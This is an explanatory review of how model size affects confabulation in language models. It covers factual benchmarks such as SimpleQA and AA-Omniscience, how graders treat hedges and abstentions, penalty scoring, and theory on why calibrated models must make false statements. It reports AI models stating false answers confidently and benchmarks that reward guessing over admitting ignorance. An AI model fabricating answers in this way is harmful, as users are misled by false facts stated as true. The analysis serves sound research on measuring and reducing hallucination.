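# Model size and confident wrong answers: what factual benchmarks show about confabulation in instruction-tuned language models

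## What counts as a confabulated answer, and how question sets detect it

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it can answer many factual questions from memory. It also gives false answers, usually in the same even tone as true ones. Larger models answer more of these questions correctly, but it is harder to say whether they also make up fewer answers. Suppose a small model can answer 20 questions in 100 and a larger one can answer 50. If both guess at the rest, the small model makes up 80 answers and the larger one 50. But if the small model declines the 80 questions it cannot answer and the larger one still guesses at its 50, the larger model gives more made-up answers as well as more correct ones.

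Size here means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. People usually give it in billions, so an 8B model has 8 billion parameters. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one maker releases under one name. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, for instance, includes models of 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B. Models in a family often share a training recipe, but not always, and researchers sometimes build a size series from more than one release. For example, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses a 72B model from the older Qwen2.5 as the largest in its Qwen3.5 series.

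A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with a blank line or another question. Further training on requests and responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, also called an instruct or chat model. Post-training is all the training after the base model is finished, including instruction tuning and, usually, learning from people's preferences between answers. During post-training, developers can also teach a model to reply "I don't know" or to avoid that reply.

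### Confabulation, and two meanings of "confident"

A confabulation is a false answer stated as fact. Most AI papers call it a hallucination, but they define that word differently. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that the model may give a different answer if asked again with a new random draw. By their definition, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital every time is not confabulating. Most benchmark papers don't make this distinction. Yeom and colleagues, for example, use "hallucinated" and "incorrect" interchangeably. A benchmark in which the model answers each question only once couldn't make the distinction anyway, because it doesn't show whether the answer would change.

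"Confident" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An answer can be confident in its wording, with no "probably" or "I'm not sure". It can also be confident in the sense that the model gave its tokens, which are words or parts of words, high probability. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. An answer without hedges need not be confident in this second sense, because even when the software always picks the most likely token, that token can have a modest probability if every alternative has a lower one. In one example from Yeom and colleagues, the most likely first token had a probability of 0.31 and began a wrong answer, but a reader could not tell that probability from the finished reply.

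The same model can be overconfident by one measure and fairly well calibrated by another, as an OpenAI experiment shows. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Separately, they asked each model the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up, as a rough estimate of the model's confidence. The models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. When confidence was measured by repetition, however, OpenAI's o1-preview was fairly well calibrated: the share of repeats that agreed on an answer roughly equalled the chance that the answer was correct.

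Benchmark scores don't cleanly measure confidence, whether that means the probability a model assigns to its answer or how firmly it words the answer. The standard graders see only the text, not the probability, and they do not always credit hedging. Under the rules that Wei and colleagues wrote, a reply that gives a wrong name and advises the user to double-check it still counts as incorrect. A wrong-answer rate from such a benchmark therefore includes some answers that are not confidently worded.

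### Where the questions come from

A question is closed-book if the model must answer it without documents or search. Much of the evidence on closed-book answers comes from four question sets, which differ a good deal in difficulty and in how their makers chose the questions.

TriviaQA, the oldest of these question sets, contains 95,956 question-answer pairs that Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). They designed the set as a reading test, with about six supporting documents per question, but researchers who study memory leave the documents out. NQ-Open also tests memory, using plainer questions from Natural Questions, a 2019 Google collection of queries that people typed into its search engine. Wei and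 colleagues consider both TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for current frontier models, but both sets remain useful for small ones.

OpenAI built SimpleQA to address that problem. Its 4,326 questions include, for example, who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change with time. A second trainer then answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed. They also required that at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models be wrong. At first, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one of these with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the set would also be useful for studying smaller models.

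Because that last requirement called for a wrong answer, a question that GPT-4 declined four times would not have qualified. SimpleQA therefore consists of questions on which OpenAI's models were already known to make things up, and wrong-answer rates on it are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions. It is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how often a user will get a false answer.

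The reference answers are fairly reliable. A third trainer answered a random 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference on 94.4%. Wei and colleagues reviewed the mismatches by hand and attributed those on 2.8% of the sampled questions to faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that contradict each other. They estimated the overall error rate at about 3%.

Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found, in *SimpleQA Verified*, that 119 questions, nearly 3% of SimpleQA, asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates and items that shared a source, rebalancing the topics, and correcting or dropping questions with conflicting sources. They also dropped 809 questions, regardless of quality, because the source websites restrict crawling by AI companies. When choosing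 among similar questions, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, so the revision selects for model failure even more directly than the original did. The questions do isolate memory, though, since models score close to perfect with search tools switched on.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) focuses on professional knowledge rather than trivia. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). An automated agent running on GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For instance, it narrowed a vague question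 about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Automation makes the set easy to extend, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favour models related to GPT-5. Unlike the SimpleQA team, they don't estimate how many reference answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions, in October 2026. Its scores cannot be compared with those from the first version. Most models score lower on the new version because the firm removed the easiest questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm also removed the 600 questions it had published, added new ones, fixed ambiguous ones, and switched to a different grading model.

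### From reply to grade

A simple way to grade an answer is to compare strings. Joshi and colleagues accepted a reply if it exactly matched the reference answer or, where the answer was the title of a Wikipedia article, one of Wikipedia's alternative names for it. Yeom and colleagues used a looser test on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where a reply passed if it contained any accepted name. A question typically has 5 to 20 accepted names.

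String matching can mark good answers wrong. When Joshi and colleagues inspected 100 supposedly wrong answers from a 2017 reading system, 3 were valid answers missing from the key, 3 had a faulty reference answer, and another 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". The looser containment test can also mark bad answers correct, since a wrong name may contain an accepted one. Yeom and colleagues list "New York Times", given where the answer is New York, among their examples of hallucination. A containment test would mark that reply correct, so it is unclear how they graded it as wrong.

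SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use another language model to grade replies. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, along with written rules and worked examples. SimpleQA's grades are correct, incorrect and not attempted, and AA-Omniscience adds partly correct. On the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the decimal, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a reliable source, the reply counts as not attempted.

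The rules differ on how to treat hedged replies. One of the worked examples that Jackson and colleagues give their grader is about the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, which Carl Ginet proposed. The model replies that it does not know who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet.

- A containment test marks the reply correct, because Ginet's name is in it.
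- The original SimpleQA rules would probably mark it incorrect. Their closest example is a reply that lists several possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, the right pair among them, and it gets that grade.
- Haas and colleagues moved that same kind of reply to not attempted, on the ground that the model never commits to one answer.
- AA-Omniscience also records the Ginet reply as not attempted.

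The same answer can thus be graded as knowledge, confabulation or abstention, depending on the benchmark's rules. If the larger models in a family tend to list several candidate answers, the family could appear to get better or worse with size solely because of the grading rules.

Numerical answers cause similar grading problems. One model, asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, answered 2,111,532. The reference figure is 2,111,578, and the original SimpleQA grader marked the reply incorrect. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer, and the headline score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change to the questions. The AA-Omniscience instructions are not fully consistent about how close a number must be. They count 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct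 when the reference is 28 million.

Replies that wrongly claim a question has no answer are also hard to classify. When asked how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance* (the correct answer is seven), a model answered that the show never gives an exact number. This statement is false and unhedged, and a viewer could fairly call it a confabulation. Haas and colleagues class it as a soft refusal, and they added examples to the grader's instructions so that such replies would consistently count as not attempted.

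Model graders may still be reliable on ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on two. But this was an informal check, and the difficult cases are mostly those where it is unclear whether a reply is a wrong answer or an abstention, which is the distinction that matters for confabulation.

### Telling a model that it may abstain

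How a model responds when it lacks an answer also depends on what the prompt allows. Before each AA-Omniscience question, Jackson and colleagues tell the model to give only the answer, with no explanation, and add that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The answer-only format leaves little room for hedging, so wrong answers on this benchmark are nearly always unhedged. Although the prompt explicitly allows abstention, all but one of the 36 models in the original test attempted at least 65% of the questions.

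Wei and colleagues describe no comparable instruction for SimpleQA, so its results are closer to a model's default habit. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku left 75.3% of the questions unanswered and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini left 0.9%, though both are small models by their makers' standards and both answered fewer than 9% correctly. The SimpleQA figures can't show which of them would appear more prone to confabulation if explicitly invited to abstain. Such an invitation also tests whether a model follows instructions, a skill that post-training teaches and that may improve with size.

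Some tests have no category for abstention. Yeom and colleagues count any reply without an accepted name as a hallucination, including "I don't know." If larger models in a family decline to answer more often, this rule will count those extra abstentions as hallucinations.

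## How accuracy, abstention and wrong answers are tied together

When a grader sorts replies into correct, wrong and abstained, the three shares add up to 100%, so a change in one has to show up in the others. Call accuracy A and the wrong-answer rate W, both as shares of all questions. The share that a model fails to answer correctly is then 1 − A. The conditional wrong-answer rate, H, is the part of that remainder on which the model gave a wrong answer:

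H = W / (1 − A)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − A gives

W = (1 − A) × H

In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues call H the hallucination rate. They add a grade for partly correct replies, but the equation still holds because they count those replies in 1 − A. In their first results, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (on its high reasoning setting) both had an accuracy of 39%, but H was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Multiplying each H by 1 − A, which is 0.61, gives wrong answers on about 39% of all questions for Grok 4 and 49% for GPT-5.

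If testers forbid abstention, or count it as an error, H is 1 for every model and W is 1 − A. A "hallucination rate" computed this way falls with model size wherever accuracy rises, and gives no information beyond accuracy. Yeom and colleagues' rule has this effect because it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination.

A test that forces models to answer can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers by default. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions. With no extra instructions, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, or 3.7 times as many. That makes H about 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 76.7% and o4-mini on 79.3%.

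Accuracy, too, depends on both what a model knows and how often it declines to answer. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% when it had to answer, so it had been declining some questions it could get right, if only by guessing.

### When a larger model gives more wrong answers

Suppose the larger of two models in a family has the higher accuracy, so its 1 − A is smaller. Its W can still be higher, but only if H grows by a larger factor than 1 − A shrinks:

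H(large) / H(small) > (1 − A(small)) / (1 − A(large))

The same condition is simpler in terms of abstention. Wrong answers increase when abstentions fall by more percentage points than correct answers rise.

In an invented example, an 8B model answers 20% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 40% of the rest, so its W is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and it abstains on the remaining 48%. A 70B model from the same family answers 50% correctly. The two models have the same W if the 70B model's H is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times the 8B model's, or 64%. If the 70B model's H is 50%, its W is 25%, and wrong answers fall with size. If its H is 70%, its W is 35%, and it gives more wrong answers than the 8B model even though it also gives more than twice as many correct ones.

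Since H can't exceed 1, the larger model can give more wrong answers only if the small model abstains fairly often. If the hypothetical 8B model had an H above 62.5%, a 70B model with 50% accuracy could not give more wrong answers even if it answered every question.

In the original SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues, the larger model gave more wrong answers in the Claude 3 family and fewer in the GPT-4o family. From Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3 Opus, correct answers rose from 5.1% to 23.5%, but abstentions fell from 75.3% to 39.6% and wrong answers rose from 19.6% to 36.9%. H, the share of responses other than correct answers that were wrong rather than abstentions, rose from 21% to 48%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both abstained on only about 1% of questions, so GPT-4o's higher accuracy meant a nearly equal drop in wrong answers, from 90.5% to 60.8%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published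 parameter counts for these models, so this comparison assumes that the models placed higher in each product line are larger.

### Refusing often and refusing the right questions

Two models that answer equally few questions correctly can still differ widely in W. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on SimpleQA with prompts that let them refuse. Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both answered about 5% correctly, but Gemma refused 16% of the questions and Qwen refused 74%. Gemma therefore gave wrong answers to about 79% of all questions, and Qwen to about 21%. Most of the answers Qwen did give were still wrong (80%, compared with 94% for Gemma).

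The table shows these two models and two other pairs of models, each pair from a single maker. The percentages are rounded, and H can be calculated from the columns before it.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | H | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5% | 16% | 79% | 83% | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.19) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 21% | 22% | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13% | 31% | 56% | 64% | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.34) |
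| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 60% | 91% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 68% | 29% | 30% | 0.34 (0.28 to 0.40) |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 27% | 44% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |

From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1, refusals fell by 25 points and correct answers rose by 21, so wrong answers rose by 4. From Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-235B, H rose from 30% to 44%, but W fell slightly, from 29% to 27%, because the larger model answered far more questions correctly and had fewer left to get wrong. Qwen3-235B is therefore more prone to confabulation than Qwen3-32B when measured by H, but slightly less prone when measured by W.

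Neither rate measures whether a model refuses the right questions. A model that refused 74% of questions at random would also have a low W, but it would withhold about three quarters of the correct answers it could have given. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index, the last column of the table, to measure which questions a model refuses separately from how many it refuses. The index is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it would get that question wrong. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the probabilities, not their size. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that its refusals have no such relation to difficulty.

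A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two runs. In the first, the model may refuse. In the second, they repeat only the refused questions and tell the model that it must answer. They then sort the questions into four groups by whether the model first answered or refused and whether its eventual answer was right or wrong. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, and that the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution. The model refuses when the first score passes one cutoff, and its eventual answer is wrong when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the cutoffs, so only the correlation between the scores, ρ, remains to be estimated. Pan and colleagues choose the ρ that makes the four counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation,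 (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

If the method works, a more cautious prompt should move the refusal cutoff but leave the Refusal Index roughly unchanged. Pan and colleagues tested this on five models with four prompts that varied in caution. They measured how much each score varied across the prompts by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio averaged 0.39 for the refusal rate and 0.09 for the Refusal Index. The index varied much more for Gemma, at 0.23.

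The two models in the GPT-4.1 pair have almost the same index, so there is no sign that GPT-4.1 is worse at picking which questions to refuse. It gives more wrong answers because it refuses much less often. But a high index doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Qwen2.5-72B has one of the highest indexes of the 16 models, and four in five of its answers are still wrong because it has learned so few of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

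The intervals are wide compared with the differences between models. GPT-4.1's interval spans 0.18, while the index ranges only from 0.12 to 0.52 across all 16 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of the questions, which leaves few answers to compare with the refusals, and its interval runs from 0.41 to 0.63. Gemma's index of 0.25 lies outside its published interval, so at least one of those figures must be wrong, and neither can support a conclusion.

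Pan and colleagues found no strong correlation between the index and parameter count, and they call model family the strongest predictor. That doesn't rule out a modest effect of size within families. The index barely differs within the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 pairs, but it is 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.12 for the lighter Flash-Lite, and 0.30 for GLM-4.5 and 0.15 for the smaller GLM-4.5-Air. The intervals are too wide for these few pairs to show whether size has such an effect.

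### Scores that penalise errors

Ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. One remedy is to subtract points for errors. For c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define the AA-Omniscience index as

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This score is 100 × (A − W), and it runs from −100 to 100. Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly, and ignore partly correct answers. Answering earns 1 point with probability q and loses 1 point with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is 2q − 1. Abstaining earns 0 points, so answering raises the expected score only if q is above 50%.

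The same reasoning works for any penalty. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected value of answering is q − L(1 − q), where q is the probability of being right. This is positive when q > L/(1 + L). A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) sets that threshold to t, so a model that can estimate q should answer only when its confidence, meaning its estimate of q, exceeds t.

- A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%.
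- A penalty of 3 gives 75%. (A 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, misprints this penalty as 2.)
- A penalty of 4 gives 80%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies it to systems that look up documents before answering.
- A penalty of 9 gives 90%.

Other studies use different scales for the same rule. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 − t, an error scores −t and an abstention scores 0. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiments instead give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. The best decision is the same on each scale. The idea is much older than language models, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input.

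On scales where abstaining earns nothing, a model that always abstains scores zero whatever the penalty. Such a model would have come fourth of the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience test, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Readers therefore need to see accuracy alongside the AA-Omniscience index, because a model can score near zero either by getting many questions right and guessing wrong on many others, or by hardly answering.

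The choice of penalty can also decide whether the larger model scores higher. With no penalty, Claude 3 Opus beats Claude 3 Haiku on SimpleQA by 23.5 to 5.1. With a penalty of 1, they nearly tie, at −13.4 and −14.5. With a penalty of 3, Haiku is well ahead, at −53.7 to Opus's −87.2. The larger model scores higher if its gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty multiplied by its increase in wrong answers. The GPT-4.1 pair would tie at a penalty of about 5, or a threshold a little above 80%. No single penalty is right for every use, because the harm from a false answer depends on what the user does with it.

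Under SimpleQA's original summary score, the F-score, the chance of being right that a guess needs in order to help rises with the model's current score. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which simplifies to 2c/(n + m) for c correct answers, n questions and m attempts. One more attempt with probability q of being right adds 2q to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever q is more than half the current F-score. A small model with an F-score of 10% gains from any guess with more than a 5% chance of being right, while a larger one at 40% needs more than 20%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the alternative.

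The Claude and GPT-4.1 comparisons above apply a penalty afterwards to replies from models that hadn't been told about it. Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust. In their 2026 experiment on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained far too little, and at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four did worse than a model that always abstains.

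Small open models respond even less to the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of models between 3B and 8B, taken from three stages of post-training. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should increase it. Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, but their choices still barely depended on the threshold.

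The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test differ from Moon's in much more than size, so comparing them can't establish that larger models follow thresholds better. The effect of the added line is a more immediate problem for comparisons of H. If one sentence can move a small model's abstention rate by 71 points, the gap in H between a small model and a large one may depend heavily on the prompt.

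## What theory and purpose-trained models predict

A model can lower its wrong-answer rate by learning more facts or by declining more of the questions it cannot answer. There are good reasons to expect larger models to learn more facts, but it is much less clear that size should make them better at declining.

### Why larger models know rarer facts

Web text repeats some facts millions of times and mentions others only once. A model has more chances to learn the common facts during training, so a small model stores mostly those, while a larger one also has room for some of the rarer ones.

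Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176B parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is rough, since only 33% of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

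Two checks suggest that models do badly on questions about rare facts because few training documents cover them, rather than because the questions are harder. People who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8B model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

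Larger models answer questions about rare facts more accurately, but the improvement is slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters grew tenfold. Kandpal and colleagues calculate that at this rate a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people. Their calculation illustrates how slowly accuracy improves with size, but it is not a forecast, because such a model would be millions of times larger than any they tested.

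Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) concluded in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that size mostly helps with popular facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues call it highly beneficial for rare ones. Mallen's team built PopQA, about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models of 6B and 20B scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions, because a gain that depends on the logarithm of size looks almost flat between 6B and 20B. Some of the 15% also comes from guessing, since models can often infer an answer such as a nationality from a person's name.

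Later work finds the same slow gain across many more models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models on them, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did not know detectably more than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. However, the fit is partly a product of how the questions were chosen, because Li dropped any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours a steady rise with capability.

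To study made-up references, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026, *Predictable Confabulations*) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the results with an automated service that Smith co-founded. Among 16 models with 1B to 405B parameters, model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. In their fitted curve, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many published works.

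In Meta's Llama family, the share of references that the service fully verified rose from 30% at 8B to 63% at 70B and 72% at 405B. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. The larger models also recalled lesser-known papers. The median real paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B base model. But the prompt required ten references and no commentary, which gave the models almost no opportunity to abstain, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are better at abstaining.

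### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried to measure the storage directly by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, nearly all chosen at random. A model could not work these out from anything else, so it had to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li used how well a model reproduced the attributes to calculate the minimum amount of information it must contain.

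After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and designs held about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, the GPT-2 design held about 1 bit per parameter. A day of the year takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so at 2 bits per parameter, storing a birthday takes a little over four parameters. At that rate, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

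Ordinary training is much less efficient, because useful facts compete with everything else in the data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models' capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Two models of equal size can therefore store very different amounts of knowledge, depending on their training data and how often it repeats each fact.

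*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) cites a newer, slightly higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, from models trained on random sequences. It also describes a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million facts, that would be on the order of a thousand parameters. Models trained with current methods come nowhere near this limit, and the number of facts they store grows in proportion to their size. A better training method could in principle change that relation.

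### Why a base model makes false statements

Limited storage can't be the only cause of confabulation, because some facts are missing from the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model that predicts text well must make false statements about such facts at a certain rate. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that are given prompts and can reply "I don't know".

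The newer proof turns a text generator into a judge of what is true. Take a set of plausible statements, of which some are valid and the rest are errors. Write V for the number of valid statements and E for the number of errors. Now make up a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues show that

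rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (the judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution.

The judge can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in generation.

1. It may accept a false statement. Every such statement has a probability above 1/E, so if the judge accepts 10% of all errors, the model must generate those errors more than 10% of the time.
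2. It may reject valid statements. If these make up 30% of the training distribution, a well-calibrated model must also give about 30% of its probability to statements below the cutoff. Valid statements can take up only a little of that, at most V/E in total, so the rest goes to errors.

Valid and false statements each make up half of the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

Suppose, for example, that a base model has learned the birthdays of half the people in a group and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for everyone else. Each person comes up equally often. As a judge, the model accepts the birthdays it knows and rejects everything else, including the true birthdays of the other half. Those true birthdays make up a quarter of the test, so the judge's error rate is 25%. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and δ is zero, so the bound is 2 × 25% − 1/364,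 or about 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is half of 364/365, or about 49.9%.

### The role of facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues predict the error rate from the training data using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is close to the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated base model can do little better than guess those dates, so it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

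The guarantee is weaker for small samples. If S is the share of mentions that occur once and N is the number of mentions, the theorem for birthdays gives, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ S − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If S is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million mentions, but less than 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% when N is large, so the bound is close to the best possible.

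The result depends most heavily on calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that if the miscalibration term δ were not close to zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so ordinary training should make δ small. That argument covers only base models. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards, but they measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is not quite the same as the calibration in the theorem.

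The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that they cannot be inferred from anything else in the data, and wrong answers must greatly outnumber right ones. The proof assumes error-free training data and prompts that resemble the training text. Neither assumption is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when they do not hold. Kalai and Vempala's original framework, as *Innovation* (2026) describes it, also defines errors so broadly that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

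Model size does not appear in the bound for facts seen once, and a larger model still can't learn a birthday that is missing from its data. Size can matter for a different kind of error, which occurs when a model is too limited to represent a pattern in its data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot distinguish when to continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

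Kalai and Vempala likewise find no statistical reason for a base model to confabulate facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. They give the example of research paper titles, which tend to appear in many places, and suggest limited capacity as one possible reason models still invent them. Later results from Smith and colleagues fit that suggestion, since larger models invented fewer references.

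### Why post-training may not remove the errors

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where a base model would guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this, because accuracy scores reward guessing. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and that the tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

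In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors and the scoring applied it, the same method scored higher than the models' ordinary answers. The experiment shows that accuracy scoring can create an incentive against abstaining, but it does not measure how far accuracy scores have shaped any model's post-training, so their influence there remains an inference.

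Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a simple program with a database of answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never confabulates, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is not a calibrated predictor of text. They also argue that better accuracy will not eliminate hallucination, because some questions have no answer that a model of any size could find.

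In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucination. Recognising ignorance may be easier for a small model in some cases. A model that has learned nothing about a subject can decline every question on it, but a model that has learned half the subject has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Li describes a case of partial knowledge. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that a Chinese computer-security contest called USTC Hackergame existed, but it invented names for the challenges. By April 2026, several newer models could list real ones.

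### Training models on a known set of facts

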